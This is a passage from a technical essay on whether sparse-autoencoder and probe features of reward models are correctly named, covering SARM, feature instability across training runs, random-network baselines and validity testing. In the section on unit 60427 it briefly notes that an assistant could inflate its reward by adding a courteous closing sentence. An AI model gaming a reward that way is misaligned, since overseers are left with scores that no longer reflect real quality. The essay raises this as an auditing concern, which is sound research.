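where $d$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Over a whole sequence of steps the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Every plan from the same start thus gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. The free constant in a chat reward model is a one-step analogue, with the prompt as the starting state.

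This constant does not affect best-of-n sampling, which only ranks answers to one prompt, but it can change which answers are blocked by a filter that rejects every score below 2. Mixing the features leaves every score unchanged, so it affects neither use, but it invalidates the claim that a particular feature is helpfulness. Interpretation requires the data to determine far more than optimisation does, so success at training a better assistant is weak evidence that a reward model's features are named correctly. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an object is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is anything computed from it alone. Analysing the reward function therefore cannot recover what the comparisons did not determine, unless the analysis uses information from elsewhere.

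### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to train networks without labels to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each unit tracks one underlying cause of variation in the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without inductive biases, meaning built-in assumptions, about both the models and the data. For example, if helpfulness and length were independent and followed the same bell curve, then $(H+L)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(H-L)/\sqrt{2}$ would also be independent and follow bell curves. Nothing in the distribution of the data would favour the first pair over the second. In their experiments, they could not identify well-disentangled models without supervision. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the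 Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so even the ranking of two models may depend on the measure.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that each feature is absent from most texts. This assumption can distinguish between sets of features that fit the data equally well. If two independent features are each active in 10% of texts, their sum and their difference are each active in 19%, so a method that penalises activity will select the original pair. The assumption is plausible for a feature such as "mentions a medicine", but less so for helpfulness, which nearly every answer has to some degree. There seems to be little reason to expect sparsity to give helpfulness its own unit.

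The other common remedy is to train on labels. A head trained to predict helpfulness ratings won't learn $H - L$, because that would predict them badly. But it will learn whatever mixture the annotators rated. If their ratings follow $H + 0.2L$, the head will learn $H + 0.2L$, and it will predict held-out ratings better than a head that measured helpfulness alone.

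## Naming a feature from the examples it responds to

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit by running a large body of text through the network, collecting the passages on which the unit is most active, and asking a person or a language model what those passages have in common. Because an SAE can contain millions of units, language models now write most of the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced open-source software for doing this at scale, and the public directory Neuronpedia lists descriptions for many published SAEs.

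In the second step of the full procedure, described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model receives only the description and predicts where the unit will be active in other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Researchers often skip this step and keep the unscored description, which may be good enough for browsing a dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compares such labels to a helpful "variable name", but labeling a feature, like naming a variable, doesn't change what it does.

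### Face validity and content validity

A test has face validity if it appears to measure the concept it is named for. Content validity also requires that the test's items be relevant to the concept and together cover it. To build an arithmetic test, a psychologist would first decide what arithmetic includes and then write questions on each part. When naming a feature, the describer instead starts with passages that activate it and infers a concept from them. These passages will nearly always look relevant to the resulting name, but they can't show whether the feature covers the concept, because the collection excludes passages that fit the name but don't activate the feature.

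Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 answers raise an ethical consideration. One feature is active on only 100 answers, all of them among the 1,000. Another is active on all 1,000 and on 4,000 others, but most strongly on the ethical ones. The first feature misses 90% of the answers that raise an ethical consideration, and 80% of the answers that activate the second don't raise one. In Messick's terms, the first underrepresents the concept and the second includes much that is irrelevant to it. But the top ten passages could be identical for both features, and "ethical considerations" would seem an excellent name for either if we looked only at those passages.

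### SARM, a reward model built from named units

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put an SAE inside a reward model, which they call SARM. They first trained the SAE on internal states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, taking only the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text. The dictionary has 16 times as many units as the state has entries, which makes 65,536 units for the eight-billion-parameter Llama. The encoder keeps the 192 highest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues then removed all the layers above the SAE, attached a linear head to the units, and trained the result on human comparisons. The score is

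$$r = \sum_i z_i \, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ at the last token of the answer and $w_i$ is its weight in the head. Nadaf's decomposition of an ordinary reward model leaves a remainder, but this sum is exact, because the head receives nothing except the units.

SARM also performs well as a reward model. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while a Skywork model nearly twice its size scored 71.8. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the SAE's training helped. These scores are not evidence that the units' names are accurate, because SARM would compute the same rewards and get the same scores if the units had no names.

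Zhang and colleagues obtained the names after training. They ran SARM on RM-Bench, a separate set of comparisons, and sent GPT-4o passages that activated each unit. They asked it for a brief explanation and a score from 1 to 5 for how consistent the passages were. The prompt included no passages on which the unit was inactive and no prediction task.

Unit 60427 is named "Ethical considerations" and has a weight of $+7.06 \times 10^{-4}$. Zhang and colleagues list three passages for it. One invites further questions and has no ethical content, one warns against asking for sensitive information by email or text message, and one suggests discussing equality and respect instead. The name "Things an assistant writes after declining a harmful request" would fit all three at least as well. So might "courteous or responsible closing remarks", which is especially plausible because SARM reads the state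 only at the end of the answer.

The choice of name affects what an auditor would conclude from the unit's positive weight. Under GPT-4o's name, SARM appears to reward attention to ethics, which sounds reassuring. But if the unit responds to courteous closings, an assistant could raise its score by adding a polite last sentence.

Other passages in the study are just as ambiguous. A sentence praising code reusability and modularity appears under both "Calculations and programming" ($+8.01 \times 10^{-4}$) and "General advice" ($+7.63 \times 10^{-4}$). Several features can be active on one passage, so the overlap is not a mistake, but the sentence is not evidence for one name over the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an SAE without labels does not guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

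### Names that predate the training

When Zhang and colleagues trained SARM on comparisons, they froze the SAE encoder but continued to train the layers beneath it. The encoder therefore still mapped a given internal state to the same activations, but a given text could now produce a different state. Suppose a unit was active on discussions of privacy in the original Llama. If comparisons favour courteous closings, training can lower the loss by moving the states for such closings towards that unit's direction, which makes the unit active on them. The training objective at this stage also has no penalty for poor reconstruction, so it does not keep the dictionary faithful to the new states.

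SARM's names avoid this problem because GPT-4o based them on activations recorded after training. Names borrowed from the original language model would still be subject to it, so before reusing them, a developer would need to run the same texts through both networks and check that each unit is still active on the same ones.

Papers often borrow feature names. *SparseRM* (2025), a preference model built on SAE units, takes its descriptions from the Neuronpedia directory. Its ten most important units for a test of truthfulness include one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" but also one described as "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Neuronpedia's records can also be incomplete. *Follow the Features* (2026) reports that three of the four units that mattered most to its method for selecting training data had no activation records there, so nobody could check their descriptions. The fourth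 was most active on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in words like "Let's", which did not clearly match its description.

### Editing the weight of a safety unit

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change SARM's preferences by editing a single weight. They scored each unit by how often it was active in contexts associated with safety, based on the chosen and rejected answers in RM-Bench's safety section. They then multiplied the highest-scoring unit's weight by a constant and compared rewards on RewardBench 2 before and after. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts clearly rose, while rewards for everything else, pooled into one group, hardly changed.

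Multiplying the weight $w_i$ by $c$ changes the reward of any answer to

$$r' = r + (c-1)\, w_i \, z_i$$

so the shift was certain for any answer on which the unit is active with a nonzero weight. What the experiment adds is information about *where* the unit is active. It was active on many of the preferred safety answers in a dataset that had played no part in selecting it, which is a real result.

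The graph is weaker evidence that the unit measures safety. If good answers to dangerous requests tend to contain apologies or refusals, a unit that detects apologetic wording would produce the same graph. The comparison group also mixes the rejected answers to safety prompts with answers on all other subjects, so a shift among the rejected answers could go unnoticed. Looking at those rejected answers separately would show whether the unit responds to safe answers or only to dangerous topics. Zhang and colleagues selected the unit by its activation statistics, without using GPT-4o's description, so the experiment did not test the description.

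### Features that miss most cases

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests how often features fail to activate on text that should activate them. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten that did so most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar passages without seeing a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

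They applied this to an SAE with about a million units, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new passages were poor examples, human annotators compared 62 that had not activated their features with the original examples. The annotators rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of other passages that did activate the feature.

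The 6% probably underestimates the problem. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the sampled features because they were active too rarely or became inactive when the passages were cut short. The new passages also closely imitated the ones the feature already responded to, so a feature could pass this test and still miss the less typical cases that its name covers.

One reason for such misses is that a TopK SAE, the kind SARM uses, keeps only the $k$ strongest units active, so a small change in wording can make a unit inactive. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 with different values of $k$ and measured how often an active unit stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare units, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the average rate fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$, even though the SAEs reconstructed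 the states better. Common units were much more stable. SARM uses $k = 192$, but its internal state is also larger than GPT-2's. Relative to state size, its $k$ corresponds to about 36 in GPT-2, so its losses may be closer to those at $k = 32$. Some losses are also legitimate, since a unit for a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word.

### One description, many features

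A description can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two language models. Human experts had given them only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, though according to the experts' notes, some of these were specific to algebra or scientific writing. On average, knowing a label leaves about as much uncertainty about which feature it describes as a choice among seven features.

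These figures somewhat overstate the practical problem, because the 722 features come from many layers of two networks. Two layers may well represent plural nouns similarly, and someone studying one layer has fewer features to confuse. McCann did not test machine-written labels, but expects them to collide more often. Longer labels might match word for word less often, but SARM's names "General advice" and "Guidance and support" suggest that differently worded labels can describe the same concept.

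The usual prediction test cannot detect collisions, where one description fits several features, because it compares a description with the activations of one feature at a time. "Plural nouns" can score highly for each of several features that are active on plural nouns. McCann proposes a test that compares a feature $f$ with each neighbour $g$, meaning a feature that is active on much of the same text. A language model receives the description of $f$, one passage that activates $f$ but not $g$, and one that activates $g$ but not $f$. The score is how often the model rates the first passage as more likely to activate $f$, and a score of 0.5 means that the description does not distinguish the two features. McCann has not yet run the test, but SARM's code-reusability passage suggests an obvious first pair.

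### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, whose features have machine-written descriptions. One feature in layer 29 is described as "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". Coffee is a far more common subject than coffins, so the model that wrote the description may never have received a passage that showed the difference.

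Ronge and colleagues found similar errors in other features. A feature for "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, whose description mentions drinks and "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. In one layer, five features had descriptions involving coffee, such as café culture or coffee's cultural significance. They chose ten terms to match each description and compared the five features' responses. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four for only two of the five lists.

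Ronge and colleagues selected these examples by hand, so the examples cannot show how common such errors are. Several other features in the study behaved as described, including a second coffee feature that also responded to German and Japanese text. But an auditor who read only the descriptions could not have told the two coffee features apart.

Other studies report similar errors. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature that Neuronpedia described as responding to third-person singular verbs actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), a feature associated with procedural and evaluative language also responded to common function words. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored nearly as high as trained SAEs on interpretability, so a feature's top passages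 can be coherent even when the dictionary is untrained.

### Testing a name on near misses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, grades the evidence for a feature's description. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, as it does for most of SARM's names. It is moderate if the description predicts activations on new positive and negative examples. It is stronger if the description also holds up when tested against counterexamples and hard negatives (passages that resemble the positive ones but should leave the feature inactive) and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

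Random new examples are not enough to test a feature's name. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that if a feature is active on only 0.01% of tokens, a random sample will often contain no positive cases. A sample of 1,000 independently drawn tokens has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the prediction "never active" would be perfectly accurate. They also found that the features accounting for the largest share of activation tend to be less interpretable than the rest. For a reward model, it would make sense to start by testing the units that contribute most to the score.

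The negative examples should come from the rival names. For SARM's unit 60427, a researcher could write answers that end in these ways:

| End of the answer | Prediction from "ethical considerations" | Prediction from "courteous closing" |
|---|---|---|
| A blunt warning not to share patients' records | Active | Inactive |
| An offer to suggest more pasta recipes | Inactive | Active |
| The same warning, then an offer of further help | Active | Active |
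| The boiling point of ethanol | Inactive | Inactive |

Only answers like those in the first two rows can help distinguish between the names, and they may be rare in ordinary data. Suppose that 80% of ethical answers end courteously but only 20% of the others do. A feature that responds only to courteous endings would then predict ethical content with an AUROC of 0.80, which looks fairly good. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

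Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that choosing negative sentences that resemble the positive ones exposed overly broad descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes positive examples from every quarter of the feature's activation range, and its harder negatives are passages where a feature with a similar direction is active. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

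The most demanding test so far, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), examined features that seemed to represent reasoning in ordinary language models. In each of 22 settings, it selected the 100 features that best distinguished worked reasoning from ordinary web text. It then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the setting, although the text still contained no reasoning.

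A second test covered 248 of the features that passed. Gemini 3 Pro suggested what each feature detected, wrote passages with the same style but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the style. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

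This is strong evidence against taking the name "reasoning" literally, but the procedure is deliberately hard to pass. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that is right 95% of the time will probably fail if a capable adversary keeps searching. To estimate how often a feature is wrong, a researcher would also need to choose a set of near misses in advance and report the results for all of them.

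## Repeated training runs, untrained networks and shuffled labels

Near-miss tests examine a finished feature, but researchers can also test the procedure that produced it. They can repeat the procedure to see whether the same feature comes back, or run it on untrained networks or shuffled labels, where there is nothing meaningful to find. Nearly all the results so far come from ordinary language models, not reward models.

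What to change in a second run depends on the feature. A linear probe or an ArmoRM head normally has one best solution for a given set of labels, so refitting it with another random seed changes almost nothing. An informative repeat needs new labels or a new network. SAE training, by contrast, starts from random weights and can reach many different solutions, so two runs on identical data can produce different dictionaries.

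### Matching the features of two runs

The order of units in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair the units of two dictionaries before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired the units one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a unit as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

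By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 units. For a dictionary of about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the units in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared units seemed interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a prediction test. The unit paired with it in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words.

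Requiring a cosine of 0.7 may be too lenient for a reward model, even though two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost never reach 0.1. If $w$ has length 1 and a unit's direction has an alignment of 0.2 with it, a unit from another run with a cosine of 0.7 to the first could have any alignment between −0.56 and 0.84. A feature counted as the same in both runs could therefore raise the reward in one dictionary and lower it in the other. The extremes are improbable, but anyone who reports that reward features recur should also report whether their alignments with $w$ are similar.

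### Larger dictionaries split features and merge them

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs as dictionaries grew. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same trend. Across seeds, 91.8% of units matched in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also kept 64 units active at a time instead of 32, which Paulo and Belrose found lowers overlap too, so size may not fully explain the drop.

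*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 units to find out what the additional units in a larger dictionary do. It classed a unit in the larger dictionary as new if its decoder had a cosine below 0.7 with every decoder in the smaller one, and 657 units qualified. One of them responded to "make sure", and the closest decoders in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with its decoder. Inserting new units into the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, because they added information it had been missing. The reconstructions tended to get worse when the other units were inserted, because those units duplicated information already in the dictionary.

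Some of those other units are fragments of a broader one. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, a unit for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate units for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. But larger dictionaries also merge features, because merging can make the description sparser. For example, six units can describe any combination of three shapes and three colours, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine units can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own unit, so that only one has to be active.

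To look for mergers in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdown is incomplete, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

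There seems to be no natural dictionary size for identifying what a reward model rewards. A small dictionary might have one unit for apologies, while a large one might have separate units for apologies in medical, legal and coding answers, each with a small effect on the average score. An auditor who looked at only one of these narrower units could wrongly conclude that apologies hardly matter.

### Single features vary while their subspaces recur

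With only two runs, a researcher can't tell a feature that nearly always appears from one that appears half the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 units each on the same layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each unit in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a unit with a similar decoder vector (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

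The average unit reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few units were close to the average. Roughly half were "stable", meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 8% to 10% were "unstable", reappearing in no more than 5%. (Two tables for what looks like the same setup give 52% and 45% for the stable share.)

The 75% is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Both teams tried one-to-one matching and taking the nearest unit, and the choice made little difference. The gap probably comes from the different networks and dictionary sizes, and perhaps from Paulo and Belrose's extra condition on the encoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent effect of dictionary size. Quadrupling the dictionary reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of a Pythia model.

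Unstable units have less effect on the network. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable units as stable ones still damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less. Their descriptions were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of those for stable units.

Yet the unstable units as a group occupy a limited region of the space of internal states, and this region recurs across runs, so they are not just noise. The region's main directions in one run account for the unstable units of a second run almost as well as the second run's own main directions do. Different runs seem to divide the same region differently, much as factor analysts can choose different axes for the same factors.

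Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that this can happen. They built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that the simulation does not prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

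Some claims about a reward model can therefore remain true even when the names of its features change between runs. Suppose one run divides a plane into "ethics" and "courtesy", and another divides the same plane along different axes. The part of $w$ in the plane is the same in both cases, so a researcher can still say how strongly the reward depends directly on the plane. But the claim that the reward model gives more weight to ethics than to courtesy depends on the seed.

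The type of SAE also matters. At similar sparsity, an older design that penalises the total activation had only 0.3% unstable units, compared with 9.8% for a TopK SAE like SARM's, but it explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK units were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Pooling the features of several runs, keeping the ones that recurred most and briefly training a new dictionary from them was more promising. The new dictionary reconstructed the internal states almost as well as an ordinary one.

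### Networks that have learned nothing

A procedure for finding features should be tested on a network that has learned nothing, because a procedure that finds convincing features everywhere would be worthless. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. They had a language model describe 100 units from each SAE, then scored each description by how well the language model could use it to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones.

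In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained networks, but in the smaller models they scored worse for the random copies. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the vectors for "small" in two different sentences were unrelated.

The control suggests where the high scores come from. A random network still converts the same word into similar internal states. If the network's input is a sum of a few components out of many, it can be written as $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the components and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

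$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sum of the same few components, now pointing in new directions. An SAE can recover them even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments these did not destroy the structure and may even have strengthened it.

Features of a random network mostly detect single words, though their descriptions may suggest otherwise. For one unit in a random copy, the top passages mentioned Starkville, Tony Stark and the company Stark Raving Solutions. But according to its description, the unit represented people or entities with authority over something.

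Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens each unit responded to, which increased with depth only in the trained networks. Repeated training runs can also distinguish them. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply, although the feature descriptions could still score highly.

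The language model from which a reward model was built is a second useful baseline. If a "helpfulness" unit works equally well in that language model, training on human comparisons did not create it. If it works equally well in a random network, it probably responds to particular words. Such a unit could still be useful, such as for finding apologies, but it would not be evidence that the reward model had learned anything about helpfulness.

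### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the networks trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed random decoder directions and trained the encoder, while another fixed a random encoder and trained the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for one type of SAE on the 12th layer of Gemma 2 2B.

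| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one unit | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Only about 30% of the units with a random encoder scored above 0.7, so not every random baseline did well.

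The claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. The claim is based on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing.

Features in the soft-frozen baseline are also not purely random, because the constraint leaves them plenty of room to learn. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $t$ is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, then $0.8r + 0.6t$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with $t$. If a second run moves equally far towards $t$ from a random start at right angles to both $r$ and $t$, the two resulting directions have a cosine of only 0.36, so they would fail the usual matching test. A dictionary could therefore score 0.88 for interpretability with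 features that do not recur. On its own, a score of 0.90 is little evidence of what training found, so researchers should report it next to the baseline's 0.88.

### Arbitrary labels for a probe

Probes carry a different risk because they are trained on labels that already contain the concept. A powerful enough probe might learn the task from those labels and use the network's internal state only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels as a comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

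Their main example was part-of-speech tagging. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

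A linear probe on the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could memorise almost any assignment of tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

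The arbitrary labels need some structure that carries over to held-out answers. If a researcher shuffles helpfulness ratings across all answers, a probe of any size will have an AUROC of about 0.5 on held-out answers, because the shuffled ratings follow no pattern. Hewitt and Liang assign labels by word, and these carry over because the same words recur. Whole answers rarely recur, so their labels have to depend on some other property that does.

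*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a control probe can learn only the effect of position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

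Length is the obvious property to control for when testing a helpfulness probe. A researcher could shuffle the ratings among answers of the same length and train a control probe on them. Suppose the real probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and the control probe 0.74. Length alone is then enough to achieve 0.24 of the real probe's 0.30 advantage over guessing. The real probe might still rely on something better than length, but its AUROC is little evidence that it does.

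Selectivity has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the study, although another test in the study indicated the opposite. Subtracting the control accuracy assumes that the internal states do not contain the control labels, but they do contain the word's identity, which determines the label. Selectivity therefore seems safer for comparing similar probes on the same states than as an absolute measure of what the network represents.

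### Individual neurons as a fixed basis

One way to avoid unstable dictionaries is to study the network's own neurons instead. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to its input separately from the others, so rotating the neurons would generally change what the network computes. Studying neurons also requires no second training run and no choice of dictionary size. But researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts.

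Work from 2026 has weakened that objection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computations as SAE units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

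This is a good reason to try neurons before training a dictionary, but researchers still have to work out how to label them. A neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different concepts on different texts. A broad concept such as helpfulness may also have no neuron of its own. If it is spread over hundreds of neurons, a researcher has to find a weighted sum of them, which means using a probe again.

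The basis also changes when a language model is retrained from a new random start. The new model has different neurons in a different order, so they still have to be matched between runs. Reward models built from the same language model are easier to compare because each neuron starts out the same in all of them. But training on comparisons can change what a neuron responds to, as it can for SAE units.

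### Why recurrence is not enough

A procedure for finding a helpfulness feature has to find much the same feature each time it is run. Suppose that two runs each produce a "helpfulness" unit, and the activations of the two units correlate at 0.36 over the same answers. If the differences between the runs are noise unrelated to helpfulness and equally large in both, neither unit can correlate with helpfulness at more than 0.6, the square root of 0.36. A unit that appears in only one run might happen to do better, but the researcher would have to validate it separately and could not attribute its accuracy to the procedure.

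A correlation of 1 between the runs removes this ceiling, but a perfectly reliable unit can still measure length. Such a unit would probably recur in almost every run, since length varies across nearly all answers and affects many of the scores. If annotators favour longer answers, the unit would also predict helpfulness ratings much better than it predicts arbitrary labels, and it might well predict the ratings better than any unit in an untrained network. Shuffling the ratings among answers of equal length would expose the problem, but researchers would only think to do that if they already suspected length.

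## Correlational studies: agreement across methods and separation between concepts

Researchers are more likely to notice that a helpfulness feature tracks response length if they measure several concepts, each in more than one way, and compare all the correlations. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this idea into a procedure for psychological tests.

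Campbell and Fiske observed that every score depends on both a concept and a way of measuring it, a combination they called a "trait-method unit". When schoolchildren rate each other's honesty, the ratings depend partly on honesty and partly on how the children fill in rating forms, and the same habits affect their ratings of courtesy. A high correlation between the two sets of ratings could mean that honest children are courteous, or only that the same children filled in both forms. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with one method, so Campbell and Fiske required at least two concepts and at least two methods.

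They also placed reliability and validity on a single scale, running from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). For reward features, two SAE runs with different seeds are near the reliability end. An attribute head and a record of whether users came back with the same problem would be near the validity end. A head and an SAE unit in the same network fall somewhere between, because they do different calculations on that network's internal states.

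### The matrix and its rules

The multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlation between every pair of measures. Campbell and Fiske judged a matrix by four rules:

- Two methods of measuring the same concept should correlate well above zero.
- They should correlate more highly than two different concepts measured by different methods.
- They should also correlate more highly than two different concepts measured by the same method.
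- The concepts should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used. If honesty is closer to courtesy than to poise in the ratings, it should be so in the tests too.

When Campbell and Fiske applied these rules to published data, most results were poor. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. A word-association test of the same four traits correlated with the matching ratings at only 0.10 to 0.16. The peer ratings were reliable (0.74 to 0.89), so on their own they would have shown no sign of a problem. In a 1937 study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. But hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box, so the wheel seems to have measured mostly how much the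 animals ran.

### A matrix for correctness and verbosity

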